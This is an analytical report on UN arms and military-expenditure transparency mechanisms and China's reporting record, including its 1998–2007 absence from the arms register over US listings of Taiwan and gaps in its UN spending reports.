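# China's record in multilateral military transparency mechanisms and what it predicts for AI reporting

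## What the UN and treaty reporting mechanisms ask of states

Military transparency mechanisms are arrangements for governments to regularly tell one another, and often the public, what weapons they trade, what they spend on their armed forces and what those forces are for. The United Nations runs two that are open to all 193 of its members. The UN Register of Conventional Arms (the arms register) covers imports and exports of major weapons, and the UN Report on Military Expenditures (the UN spending report) covers military budgets. China has filed with both, though not continuously. It also publishes policy papers on defense and holds talks with the other recognized nuclear powers. This record spans more than thirty years and is evidence of how China might treat a duty to report on artificial intelligence. Interpreting it requires knowing what each mechanism requires, because a state that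 doesn't report breaks a rule only if a treaty obliges it to.

### Why states report on their forces

The usual argument for reporting is that a government that cannot see what arms its neighbor is buying will, out of caution, guess high and buy more itself, which alarms the neighbor in turn. In the UN General Assembly's *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), the resolution that created the arms register, member states agreed that exchanging information about arms makes "dangerous misperceptions about the intentions of States" less likely and helps governments show restraint. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures.

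Reporting is also meant to give early warning of an arms build-up. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the register, says the filings could give enough warning for preventive diplomacy. The recent example people had in mind in 1991 was Iraq, which had imported a very large arsenal before it invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

These two purposes, building confidence and giving early warning, are harder to combine than they seem. Confidence can grow out of routine filings by states that have little to hide. Early warning works only if a government preparing for war reports its purchases honestly, and that government has the least reason to do so. The UN's advisers have become more guarded about what openness can achieve. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) reports that the board, a group of outside experts, concluded that transparency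 alone is "no longer a sufficient mechanism of accountability". The board also found that reporting schemes tend to lose participants when they are not part of a broader framework.

### Voluntary, binding and inspected reporting

The General Assembly asks every member to report to both UN instruments each year, but reporting is voluntary. Under a binding scheme, states commit in advance to reporting. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, for instance, requires its parties to report their arms imports and exports every year, in nearly the same categories as the arms register. Some treaties add verification, which means checking a state's declaration by inspection or other independent means. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and relevant chemical plants, and international inspectors visit the sites.

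States can be bound to report military data without having to publish it. Wezeman and Wezeman's *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* describes the Vienna Document, an agreement that requires the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to exchange data every year on forces, major weapons and military budgets. The participants, which do not include China, keep the data to themselves.

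The Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to report almost the same data that the UN Register of Conventional Arms requests from UN members, so comparing the two helps show how much a legal duty affects reporting. According to *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman 2019), 61 percent of the treaty's parties had reported on 2017 by March 2019, compared with 25 percent of UN members for the register. States that join a treaty are probably keener on openness to begin with, so this gap overstates the effect of the duty. Better evidence comes from the states that could file with both, of which eighteen reported only to the treaty and one reported only to the register. Those eighteen had already collected the data, so the legal duty evidently moved them where a request did not. However, 39 percent of the treaty's parties still had not reported more than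 nine months after the deadline.

### The arms register

The General Assembly adopted resolution 46/36 L on December 9, 1991, by 150 votes to none with two abstentions, according to the catalogue entry for *General and complete disarmament* (1991), the group of resolutions to which it belongs. The UN Register of Conventional Arms opened on January 1, 1992. It covers seven categories of weapon, which the UN regards as indispensable to offensive operations, and the 1991 definitions set a size or performance threshold for most of them.

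| Category | What counted under the 1991 resolution (abridged) |
|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | Armored fighting vehicles of at least 16.5 tonnes with a direct-fire main gun of at least 75 mm |
| II. Armored combat vehicles | Armored vehicles built to carry four or more infantry, or armed with a weapon of at least 20 mm or an anti-tank missile launcher |
| III. Large-caliber artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 mm and above |
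| IV. Combat aircraft | Fixed-wing or variable-geometry aircraft armed and equipped to attack targets |
| V. Attack helicopters | Helicopters with guided weapons and an integrated fire-control system |
| VI. Warships | Ships and submarines of at least 850 tonnes, armed or equipped for military use |
| VII. Missiles and launchers | Guided rockets and ballistic or cruise missiles with a range of at least 25 km, and their launchers |

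Expert groups have since amended some of the descriptions, and armed drones now fall under categories IV and V. Unarmed transport planes and ground radars are still not on the list, even if they extend an army's reach. Since the early 2000s states have also been able to report small arms and light weapons, such as rifles, machine guns and portable missile launchers, under what is known in UN documents as the "seven plus one" formula. Wezeman and Wezeman point out that this addition had more to do with illicit trafficking than with confidence between governments.

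An exporter's entry gives the number of items, the recipient, and the state of origin if that is not the exporter. An importer's entry gives the number of items and the supplier. Entries do not include prices. In one of Wezeman's examples, Poland's report for 2017 has a line for 23 items of category I sent to Czechia. A government that traded nothing can send a nil report. Because some governments never trade in these weapons, the UN also accepts a "rolling" nil report that stays valid for three years.

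The Assembly "calls upon" members to report arms imports and exports, but only "invites" them to add what the resolution terms background information: data on the weapons they already hold and on those they buy from domestic producers. It meant this as a stopgap until the register expanded to cover both. More than three decades later the extra data are still optional, and of the 70 states that reported on 2022, just 12 described their holdings and 4 their domestic purchases. This seriously limits the register's use as an early warning system. A country that imports its tanks publicly reveals its build-up if it files as asked, but one with a large arms industry can file a complete and truthful report every year and reveal almost nothing about the growth of its own forces.

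Nobody at the UN checks the entries. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General records what each government sends and makes it available to the others. The text contains no inspections, no procedure for challenging a figure, and no penalty for filing late, wrongly or not at all. Analysts can still make a mirror comparison, setting the exporter's account of a transfer beside the importer's, but the two often don't match. Importers filed 83 entries for 2017, and Wezeman could match only 20 with an exporter's entry, even allowing differences of up to 25 percent in the numbers. Mismatches can occur without false reporting, because two governments may put the same vehicle in different categories or count a delivery in different years. The United States also does not report weapons that it leases or lends, while the borrower often does. The comparison is impossible when one side files nothing,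 and in a typical recent year well under half of UN members have filed.

### The UN spending report

The UN spending report is older. The General Assembly established it in December 1980, after decades of failed proposals for agreed cuts in military budgets. According to UNODA's *Information sharing on national military expenditure*, the original goal of reducing expenditure gradually gave way to transparency and trust. The General Assembly still takes up the annual results under the agenda heading "Reduction of military budgets".

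*A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau et al., 2022) sets out the definition of military expenditure that the UN General Assembly recommends. It covers everything a state pays to maintain and use its armed forces, counted as money actually spent, at current prices and in the national currency. This includes pensions, military aid to other countries, and any paramilitary force able to conduct military operations. Each government decides whether its armed police or coast guard has that ability, and there is no common accounting method. Differences between two states' totals can therefore reflect their accounting as well as their armed forces.

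A state picks one of four forms. The standardized form is a large grid, with ten columns for branches and functions of the forces and rows that run down to aircraft, ammunition and nuclear warheads. The simplified form, which dates from 2002, has a few broad headings. The single-figure form holds only a total, and the nil form is for states without armed forces. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) reproduces filings of every type. Armenia's fits in a sentence: its military spending in 2024 was 549,424,202,980 drams. Andorra wrote that it has no armed forces and spent nothing. Croatia used the simplified form for the same year. The table gives its figures in millions of euros, with the branches of the forces in the rows and the kinds of cost in the columns (the form itself has them the other way round):

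| Branch | Personnel | Operations and maintenance | Procurement and construction | Research and development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 174 | 37 | 108 | – | 319 |
| Naval | 41 | 17 | 4 | – | 62 |
| Air | 52 | 43 | 274 | – | 369 |
| Others | 10 | 2 | 2 | – | 14 |
| All branches | 277 | 99 | 388 | – | 764 |

Procurement and construction for the air force took 274 million euros, more than a third of Croatia's military spending. A neighbor can learn from this table that the country is investing heavily in air power, but not which aircraft or weapons the money bought, or how many.

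The UN prefers the standardized form, but a state's choice of form is a poor measure of its openness. Wezeman and colleagues found that no state completed the standardized grid in full detail in 2020 or 2021. Cyprus used it for 2024 but filled in only the totals column for personnel, operations and procurement. Its return therefore does not show how spending was divided between the army and the navy, while Croatia's shorter form does.

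As with the register, the UN publishes the figures without auditing them. UNODA's older page *Military Expenditures* says that by making the numbers public the UN "encourages their verification and analysis", which leaves that work to other governments and research institutes.

### Defense white papers and the P5 process

A defense white paper is a public government document that sets out a country's defense policy, forces and spending. No UN rule requires one or prescribes its contents, though states may attach a white paper to their spending report. China's white papers are issued by the State Council, its cabinet. The State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in 2006* (2006) has ten chapters, on subjects including the security environment, defense policy, the army, the armed police, the defense industry, expenditure and international cooperation, with appendices on military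 exchanges and joint exercises. Because the government chooses the headings, it can omit a figure without leaving a blank cell for readers to notice.

The P5 are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since 2009 their officials have met, in what is known as the P5 process, to discuss nuclear doctrine, the reduction of nuclear risks and the vocabulary they use for both. China led the work on a shared glossary of nuclear terms. The process has no secretariat or inspectors. It mostly produces discussion and agreed text, which researchers cannot score as filed or not filed, as they can a register report.

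### Intentions and capabilities

Much of the argument over China's record is about what kind of information a state owes to others. Transparency of intentions means disclosing policy and purpose, such as China's pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, which it has repeated since its first nuclear test in 1964. Transparency of capabilities means disclosing the numbers, types, locations or performance of weapons and forces, such as how many warheads a state holds.

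The two kinds of disclosure fail in different ways. A pledge about intentions is easy to publish, but inspectors cannot verify it and later leaders can drop it. A figure for tanks or warheads can be checked against satellite images or a supplier's records, but publishing it may show a stronger rival exactly where a weaker state is vulnerable. The two UN instruments collect capability data almost exclusively, which is meant to help readers draw sound conclusions about intentions. White papers contain both kinds of disclosure. The stated aim of the Chinese government's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), to explain a "defensive national defense policy" and help other countries understand it, concerns intentions.

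### Data year and filing year

Every report has a data year, which is the period its figures cover, and a filing year, which is when the government submits it, usually one year later. For example, UNODA (2026) asked governments to submit their register reports on 2025 by May 31, 2026, so a report submitted on time has a data year of 2025 and a filing year of 2026. The spending report works the same way, with a deadline of April 30.

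The year a state files a report is easily confused with the year the data cover, as China's first spending reports show. In September 2007 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation* (2007) that the country would report its expenditure "for the latest fiscal year", which was 2006. A year later, *China submits 2007 military expenditure report to UN* (2008), from the state news agency Xinhua, described a second filing. "China's 2007 report" can therefore mean the report filed in 2007 or the one covering 2007. Specialist sources also differ in which year they use. Wezeman and colleagues date the spending report's record participation, 81 states, to 2002, while Wezeman and Wezeman give the same 81 for 2001. Both are right, since the first count uses the filing year and the second uses the data year.

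Differences in fiscal calendars also make the figures harder to compare. Bangladesh's figures for "2024" cover July 2023 to June 2024. Many governments have not closed their accounts by April, so they report planned rather than actual spending. Belarus's 2025 filing included one table for 2024 and another for 2025, which had barely begun.

The Secretary-General's annual report on military spending includes only the national reports that governments sent in time for its preparation. The 2024 edition had 57, and three more arrived after publication. A state missing from the printed document may have filed late, as China did with its register report for 2017, so confirming that a government did not report also requires checking the online databases.

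## Why China left the UN arms register and why it came back

China reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms for the register's first five data years, 1992 to 1996, but for none of the next nine. Its diplomats blamed the United States, which was listing arms deliveries to Taiwan in its own reports, and said China would report again once the listing stopped. In 2006 the United States agreed to stop, and China resumed reporting in 2007. That sequence fits the stated reason well, but two other explanations are worth testing. China may have disliked disclosing its arms trade and used Taiwan as an excuse to stop, or it may have come back to repair its reputation after it destroyed a satellite in January 2007.

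### The American footnote

In the register's early years, China regularly complained that the reporting requirements were close to too burdensome and even a potential threat to national security, according to Chalmers and Greene (1999) in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*. It still filed a report in each of the first five rounds.

Taiwan is not a UN member and the UN does not ask it for a return, so its arms purchases appear in the register only if its suppliers report them. The United States first included them in its return for 1996, which it filed in 1997. China protested that year that the deliveries were "neither legitimate nor transfers between sovereign States" and asked the UN to delete such entries from future annual reports. It also filed its own return in 1997, so the first American listing did not end its participation.

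In 1998 the United States listed Taiwan again, in a footnote to its return for 1997. The footnote gave 30 M-60 battle tanks, 60 F-16 fighters, 9 AH-1 attack helicopters and 248 AIM-7 missiles. Chalmers and Greene read the use of a footnote instead of the main table as an American acknowledgment that exports to Taiwan had a special character. They also thought there was a strong case for reporting the weapons somewhere, because the Taiwan Strait was one of the likelier places for a war and the register exists to reveal build-ups in such places. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that Taiwan was the world's largest importer of major weapons in 1997.

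No other supplier reported its sales to Taiwan. In 1997 France delivered an estimated 24 Mirage 2000-5 fighters with their missiles and three frigates. These made up 62 percent of French arms exports that year, and France left them all out of its return. The next year, China complained at the UN about the one country that did report its sales. Suppliers could conclude that incomplete reporting avoids disputes, since France stayed out of this one by omitting most of its arms exports.

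The UN Secretariat publishes the returns and has no procedure for removing an entry. It tried to stay out of the quarrel by printing a notice that it had reproduced the documents as received and that the names in them "do not imply the expression of any opinion whatsoever" about the legal status of any country, territory or area. The Secretary-General's report on 2005, United Nations (2006), still carried the same notice eight years later. The notice protected the Secretariat but did not resolve China's objection to the American figures appearing in a UN document at all.

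### The withdrawal

China missed the May 31, 1998 deadline for reporting on 1997. Late returns are common, so nobody could yet tell that China would never file this one. In July the government published a defense white paper whose chapter *Arms Control and Disarmament* still described China as a participant in the register. The white paper also gave China's totals for 1992 to 1996, listing exports of 354 tanks, 204 artillery pieces, 168 missiles and launchers, 73 combat aircraft, 14 warships and 2 armored vehicles, and imports of 144 missiles and launchers, 48 combat aircraft and 2 warships. Either the government had not yet decided to leave or the people drafting the white paper did not know that it had.

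The Secretary-General's report of September 2, 1998, contained 93 national returns and none from China. On November 5, the Chinese delegate Pang Sen explained why in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. He said that China had taken part since 1993 "on an experimental basis", according to the verbatim record, the United Nations' *First Committee 24th Meeting* (1998). He said the register was for lawful transfers between sovereign states, and the American "so-called footnotes" had politicized it, "thus compelling China to suspend its participation". China abstained on that year's resolution supporting the register, which the committee adopted by 112 votes to none with 12 abstentions. Deen (1998) reported in *United Nations*, a dispatch for the news agency IPS, that China had vowed to stay away unless Washington kept Taiwan off its list.

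Pang's reading of the rules was arguable. The reporting form, as reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Register of Conventional Arms 2007*, has a column for "Final Importer State(s)", which favors China's view. But the form's explanatory notes describe a transfer as the movement of equipment into or out of national territory and a change of title and control, without requiring the recipient to be a sovereign state. The dispute was therefore over a gap in the rules that member states did not close until 2006.

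### How 1996 became the date of the exit

Many later accounts say that China left the register in 1996. This error spread mainly through Chinese statements. When China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the return in September 2007, it said that "since 1996" a certain country had been providing data on its arms sales to Taiwan, and that this had impelled China to suspend its reporting. The year referred to the American reports, and the ministry did not say when the suspension began. In the state-run newspaper China Daily, Zhu (2007), *Major step in military opening*, applied the year to the suspension, writing that China "was forced to suspend its reporting in 1996". China Economic Review's *China to increase military transparency*, a news brief based on an Associated Press story, said that China had given no data since 1996. The ministry then repeated its ambiguous sentence on a standing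 reference page, *UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2011).

The suspension is easy to misdate because the data year and the filing year differ. China's last return before the break and the first United States return to list Taiwan both covered 1996 but were filed in 1997. "No data since 1996" is therefore defensible if it means that 1996 was the last year covered, but "suspended in 1996" is wrong. *Arms Trade Dips But Still Brisk in 2006*, an article from the Arms Control Association, an American group that follows weapons policy, dates the absence "since 1997", the year China filed its last return before the break.

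Pang said in his speech that the United States had listed Taiwan for "three consecutive years", but Chalmers and Greene count only two returns that did so. Their count is probably more reliable, because they studied the returns closely each year. Pang may have been counting the calendar years 1996, 1997 and 1998.

| Data year | Filing year | China's return | U.S. return on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
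| 1992–1995 | 1993–1996 | Filed | No listing |
| 1996 | 1997 | Filed; protest to the UN the same year | Deliveries listed |
| 1997 | 1998 | None; suspension announced in November | Deliveries listed in a footnote |
| 1998 | 1999 | None | 355 weapons listed |
| 1999–2005 | 2000–2006 | None | Washington agrees in summer 2006 to end the listing |
| 2006 | 2007 | Reporting resumes | No listing |

China complained when the United States first filed figures on Taiwan, but it kept reporting and left only after the second filing. The date matters because an exit in 1996 would have come before either filing, so Taiwan could not have been the reason.

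### What the absence hid

SIPRI put China's exports of major weapons at $170 million in 1997, less than 1 percent of the world total of $25.2 billion. Chalmers and Greene still counted China among the major arms exporters, and they considered its departure from the register serious for that reason and because China is a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

Some Chinese exports stayed visible because the buyers reported them. Pakistan's return for 1997 listed 8 missiles and launchers from China. Bangladesh listed 232 Chinese tanks in its first return, for 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fewer Countries Submit Arms Trade Data to UN Register*. That is nearly twice the most tanks China reported exporting in any year from 1992 to 1996 (121, for 1993). The figure may be right, or Bangladesh may have included deliveries from earlier years. A Chinese return would have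 let readers compare the two countries' figures. Bangladesh's return for 2005, published by the United Nations, again listed Chinese weapons, including six air-to-air missiles.

China's own arms purchases were easier to track because its main suppliers kept reporting. Russia's report for 1997 listed a warship exported to China. In August 2007, before China had filed anything new, analysts could see from the reports for 2006 that Russia had sent it two warships and 944 missiles and missile systems, and that Ukraine had sent it 590 missiles and missile systems.

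China's trade with buyers that also did not report disappeared from the register. Iran was the most likely case. China had been one of its prominent suppliers, and Chalmers and Greene noticed that Iran's figures had always exactly matched those its suppliers had already submitted. They suspected that Iran might stop reporting too. It did report some Russian weapons for 1998, but by 2007 the Arms Control Association could find no Iranian report since 1999.

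Chalmers and Greene feared that a long Chinese absence would threaten the register's legitimacy and encourage other unhappy governments to weaken it. By the autumn of 1999, only 74 governments had reported on 1998, when more than 90 was normal, though many of the missing governments usually had nothing to declare. Participation later recovered. The register had 101 returns on 2005 by July 2006, and by then about 120 governments reported in a typical year. The register could evidently function without China, yet member states eventually changed its rules in China's favor.

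### How Washington stopped listing Taiwan

After China left the register, the United States at first continued to report its arms transfers to Taiwan. In May 1999 it filed a return for 1998 in which Taiwan was the largest recipient of American weapons, with 355, including 52 F-16s and 120 tanks, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reports 1998 Arms Transfers to UN*.

Two months earlier Chalmers and Greene had advised the opposite. They argued that suppliers should disclose their sales to Taiwan in reports to their own legislatures and in smaller exchanges, such as those within the European Union or the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their arms export controls. If suppliers had to choose between listing Taiwan in the UN register and having China take part, they should choose China's participation for the time being. Chalmers and Greene conceded that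 leaving Taiwan out ran against the register's aims, but they judged that China, having made an issue of the matter, was unlikely to back down, and that the fight would weaken the register without making the Taiwan Strait any safer. China did not back down, and seven years later the United States did roughly what they had proposed.

The change came through the panel of government experts that the UN convenes every three years to review the register. China kept taking part in these reviews after it stopped reporting. According to its foreign ministry, it was active in every expert group, so it could help rewrite the register's rules while contributing no data. The 2006 group opened its first session on February 27, according to the UN's *Fifth Expert Review of Register of Conventional Arms at Headquarters*. Its Argentine chairman later told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum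 in Geneva, that the group had reached agreement on July 28.

The group affirmed that the register should include only transfers among UN members. Reaching Critical Will (2006), the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, noted that this excluded both Taiwan and Palestine and that China would therefore report again. China got the principle it had asserted since 1997, or something close to it. The United States could leave Taiwan out of its reports under a general rule about UN membership, without endorsing China's claim to the island.

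That summer the United States agreed to leave Taiwan out of its future returns, the Arms Control Association reported. The most likely motive is the one Chalmers and Greene had suggested, that Chinese participation was worth more to the register than the entries on Taiwan. On August 23, after the experts had reached agreement, China's delegate in Geneva still said only that China would contribute once a "certain country" stopped registering its arms trade with Taiwan. By October 27 China was satisfied. The United Nations' *First Committee 22nd meeting* (2006) records the Chinese delegate Cheng Jingye telling the committee that the country had "corrected the disputed practice this year", and that China had therefore voted for the resolution on the register. The resolution passed by 141 votes to none with 23 abstentions, and the UN General Assembly later endorsed the experts' recommendations.

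The United States continued to deliver weapons to Taiwan, but the UN's figures did not include them. The Arms Control Association's *Global Arms Exports Soar in 2007* counts 1,403 weapons that the United States delivered to 23 countries that year, "not including Taiwan". The U.S. Department of State's return for 2007 has no entry or footnote for Taiwan. A note at the end refers readers to a department web page for more information on American transfers, which is close to the solution that Chalmers and Greene had recommended. This arrangement permanently excluded Taiwan, the world's top-ranked arms importer in 1997, from the register, whoever supplied its weapons.

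China announced its return to the register on September 2, 2007. The foreign ministry said that the country concerned had stopped the behavior China objected to, and that China would resume submitting yearly data on its imports and exports in the seven categories, starting that year. In the same statement, it promised to begin reporting its military spending. That year's May deadline had already passed, and in mid-August the Arms Control Association had named China and France as the two key exporters that had not yet reported.

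### Taiwan as the explanation

There is a strong case that China left for the reason it gave. It objected to one practice, said in advance what would bring it back, and returned when the practice ended. Governments looking for a pretext usually set a condition that others can't meet, or add another once the first is met.

China has also cut off arms control contacts over Taiwan on other occasions. In September 1992, two weeks after President Bush decided to sell Taiwan 150 F-16s, China told Washington it would skip talks on Middle East arms among the five permanent members of the Security Council (Los Angeles Times, *China to Skip U.N. Talks on Mideast Arms*). In July 2024 it suspended discussions on a new round of arms control consultations with the United States because, its foreign ministry said, Washington had kept selling weapons to Taiwan (Wang 2024, *Arms control consultations with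 US halted*).

In those two cases, in 1992 and 2024, China was protesting against the sales themselves. It left the register because Taiwan appeared, under UN auspices, in a list of transfers between states. It returned in 2007, although the sales were continuing, because it had demanded a change in a UN document. France's experience also points to this motive, since its large unreported deliveries to Taiwan did not figure in China's case for leaving. States can easily avoid this kind of grievance when they draft the rules of a reporting scheme, but this case suggests that it is hard to fix afterward, since the fix took nine rounds of reporting without China.

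### Dislike of disclosure

Chalmers and Greene were emphatic that China's exit was "not due to dissatisfaction with the Register's transparency requirements". They took some comfort from this, reasoning that if the most serious defection up to then was over symbolic politics, the duty to report had become fairly well accepted.

Their own evidence complicates that account. Besides the early complaints about burden and security, they name China, Russia and India as the main obstacles to a norm of reporting each weapon's type and model, and they list China among the countries that refused to extend the register to military holdings and domestic procurement. In his November 1998 speech, after discussing Taiwan, Pang added that China "still has different views" on convening another expert group to develop the register and on further work in the Conference on Disarmament. China abstained in the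 separate votes on both points.

China's actions in 2006 and 2007 are a fair test of how much these objections had to do with its leaving. At the October 2006 meeting, the committee again voted separately on the paragraphs about the next expert group and the Conference on Disarmament, and this time China voted for both. The register had also become more demanding. In 2003, experts had lowered the artillery threshold from 100 to 75 millimeters and added shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and in 2006 they lowered the warship threshold from 750 tonnes to 500. A government that had left to escape disclosure would have been unlikely to return to a wider register. China also volunteered five years of its register totals in the July 1998 white paper, after the deadline for the sixth return had passed, which is further evidence that it did not leave to escape disclosure.

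These points are evidence against the view that China left because it disliked disclosure, but they do not show that it had come to favor disclosure. The extra categories were minor, and data on holdings and domestic procurement, to which China objected most firmly, remained optional. In the speech welcoming the settlement, Cheng also said that "Attempts to enforce a uniform level of transparency are inappropriate." China had taken a similar position in Geneva that August, when it joined Russia and India in expressing reservations about total transparency.

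The record also doesn't rule out a weaker version of the disclosure explanation. China may have seen little value in telling others about its arms trade, in which case it would have given up little by leaving the register in protest over Taiwan. The protest would then explain why China left when it did, and indifference to the register would help explain why it could stay away for so long.

### Reputation after the anti-satellite test

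In January 2007 China used a rocket-launched weapon to destroy one of its own old satellites. It also announced a defense budget of 351 billion yuan for the year, an increase of 17.8 percent. China returned to the register that September, and the military news site DefenceTalk linked the return to alarm over the satellite test and the budget. It is reasonable to infer that China was trying to reassure foreign governments.

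The chronology suggests that the satellite test did not cause China's return to the register. Chinese diplomats named their condition in 1998, repeated it in August 2006 and declared it met in October 2006, about three months before the test. The first report due after the American change was the one for May 2007. China filed late, but it still returned at the first opportunity, and outside observers had expected it to because of the deal on Taiwan. At most, the test may have affected how much Beijing publicized a step it was already going to take.

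The Chinese military strategist Peng Guangqian told Zhu that the decisions "were not made as a result of pressure from any other country". This is weak evidence, because a state newspaper would be expected to print such a denial whether or not it was true. More informatively, Peng also said that China was already highly transparent about its policies and strategy, and gave its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first as the example. That pledge concerns China's intentions, whereas the decisions announced that week concerned numbers.

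Concern for its reputation better explains the other half of the September announcement, China's decision to start filing the UN spending report. China could have filed since the early 1980s. No dispute over Taiwan had stopped it, and the 2006 settlement did not oblige it to start. It chose to begin in a year when its budget had grown steeply and foreign analysts were saying that its real spending might be several times the published figure.

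## Which UN reports China has filed since 2007

In September 2007, China committed to sending the UN two reports a year, one on its arms trade and one on its military spending. It has filed the arms report for nearly every year researchers have been able to check, but has filed the spending report much less consistently. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists Chinese spending reports at the UN for only eight of the nineteen years from 2006 to 2024, but the Chinese government says it has reported its spending every year.

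### The record by data year

The Secretary-General's yearly document and UNODA's online databases each omit some national reports. When Wezeman counted the register reports covering 2017, he found that Austria, Moldova, Monaco and Mongolia had filed through a discontinued UN database and so were missing from the printed document. Reports from Belarus, Greece and Italy were in print but in neither the old database nor the new one. UNODA acknowledges that technical difficulties keep some register reports out of its database, and it posts those separately.

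The table therefore combines the UN's printed documents, CSIS's list and SIPRI's surveys. "Unconfirmed" marks years for which the surveys of 2019, 2021 and 2023 do not show whether China filed.

| Data year | Arms register | UN spending report |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Filed late, in 2007 | Filed late, in 2007 |
| 2007 | Unconfirmed | Filed late, by September 2008 |
| 2008 | Unconfirmed | Filed |
| 2009 | Unconfirmed | None on CSIS's list |
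| 2010–2015 | Filed every year | None on CSIS's list |
| 2016 | Filed | None on CSIS's list or in the UN's 2017 document |
| 2017 | Filed late, by March 2019 | Filed |
| 2018 | Filed | None on CSIS's list, in the UN's 2019 document or in SIPRI's 2021 count |
| 2019 | Filed | None on CSIS's list or in SIPRI's 2021 count |
| 2020 | None by the end of 2021 | Filed late, after 2021 |
| 2021 | Unconfirmed | Filed by the end of 2023 |
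| 2022 | Filed in 2023 | Filed late, after 2023 |
| 2023 | Unconfirmed | None on CSIS's list or in the UN's 2024 document |
| 2024 | Unconfirmed | Filed late, after the UN compiled its 2025 document |

Most of the register column comes from SIPRI's work on the largest arms exporters. In their survey of filings made in 2021, Wezeman and Wezeman wrote that, of the ten largest exporters, only China and the United States had not reported that year, and that both had reported every year in the previous decade. Those ten reports cover data years 2010 to 2019. China's report on 2017 was late but had arrived by March 2019, as had those of France, India and the Netherlands. It apparently covered small arms as well as the seven main categories of weapon. *National Reports on Small Arms Exports and Imports* (2018), a UN register source cited by the firearms database GunPolicy.org, lists China's small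 arms exports for 2017 as 1,940.

The one confirmed gap is the report on 2020, which was due in May 2021. When China suspended its participation in 1998, it announced the decision and named its condition for returning, but this time neither China nor the United States gave a public reason. Wezeman and Wezeman called China's absence "a major setback" but noted that late reports are common. Two more reports on 2020, one of which could be China's, reached the UN after they had closed their count. China was filing again by 2023, when Wezeman and Wezeman found that Russia was the only one of the ten largest exporters not to report on the previous year.

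The timing of several spending reports has to be inferred by comparing CSIS's list with older counts. DefenceTalk's *China sends report to UN on military spending* (2008), an Agence France-Presse story, dates the announcement of the second report to September 4, 2008, four months after the April 30 deadline. At the end of 2021, SIPRI found that China's latest report was for 2017. CSIS now lists one for 2020, so that report must have arrived, or at least become public, more than eight months after it was due.

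The report for 2022 was also late. SIPRI could not find it at the end of 2023, when 62 states had reported on that year. The UN's total for that round later reached 64, so a Chinese report could have arrived in 2024 or 2025. The United Nations document of July 2025 lists 62 states that had reported by June 12. China is not among them, so its report for 2024 came at least six weeks late. Altogether, at least five of the eight reports on CSIS's list missed the deadline.

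### The claim of a report every year

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which states that China has reported its military spending to the UN every year since 2007, each time for the fiscal year just ended. If that were true, the UN would have nineteen Chinese reports, covering 2006 to 2024.

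The white paper's wording closely follows the original promise. In 2007 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that China would report "annually" on "the latest fiscal year", starting that year. In the white paper, China presents that plan as something it has done. Officials may have reused an old sentence without checking it, but the government is still responsible for the factual claim, which is specific and easy to test.

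Late filing is the most charitable explanation for the missing reports, and it accounts for some of them. The UN's printed documents of 2017, 2019, 2024 and 2025 contain no Chinese report, even though China did report on 2024. But late filing is a less plausible explanation for the older gaps. CSIS's page includes the defense budget that China announced in March 2026, and by then a report on 2018 would have been almost seven years overdue and a report on 2019 almost six. The report on 2023 was less than two years overdue and could still appear, but a report filed two years late is not an annual report on the previous fiscal year.

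Lost files are a more plausible explanation for the older gaps than for the recent ones. CSIS lists the reports available from the UN, and a report could be missing from that list because the UN mislaid it. For 2009 to 2015, the list is the only evidence that China did not file. The UN's printed documents from 2010 to 2016 would show whether China filed on time in those years, but until someone compares them with the list, it remains uncertain whether China sent nothing.

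The evidence for later years is firmer. The July 2019 UN document lists the 28 governments that had reported by then, and China is not among them. Two and a half years later, SIPRI found no Chinese report for 2018, and CSIS still lists none. If the white paper is right, the UN has lost eleven of China's nineteen reports, including several from the years since it began upgrading its database in 2019. China could settle the question by publishing its own copies.

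Confusion between the year a report covers and the year it was due explains less than either of these. Labeled by due year, CSIS's list becomes 2007, 2008, 2009, 2018, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025, which is still eight reports. The distinction does matter for reading SIPRI's 2023 survey, which lists China as "none since 2021". SIPRI means the report covering 2021, not one filed that year, so it agrees with CSIS that this report exists.

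The white paper's claim is therefore false for 2018 and 2019, unless the UN and two research institutes all overlooked the same reports. It is very probably false for 2016 and 2023, since a UN document and CSIS's list both contradict it. Nothing in the public record supports the claim for 2009 to 2015, but the evidence against it is weaker for those years.

### The other large powers

China's record of reporting its military spending looks less unusual beside those of the other four recognized nuclear powers. The next table shows which of them had reported in time for four of the UN's printed documents, the earliest from 2017, and includes Germany and Japan for comparison.

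| State | 2017 (data for 2016) | 2019 (data for 2018) | 2024 (data for 2023) | 2025 (data for 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | No | No | No, filed later |
| France | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | No | No |
| United States | No | No | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

France has reported fairly regularly, but the other four have not. Some of the other countries marked "No" may also have reported late. Four documents are a small sample, but Germany and Japan show that a large military power can routinely meet the deadline if it wants to.

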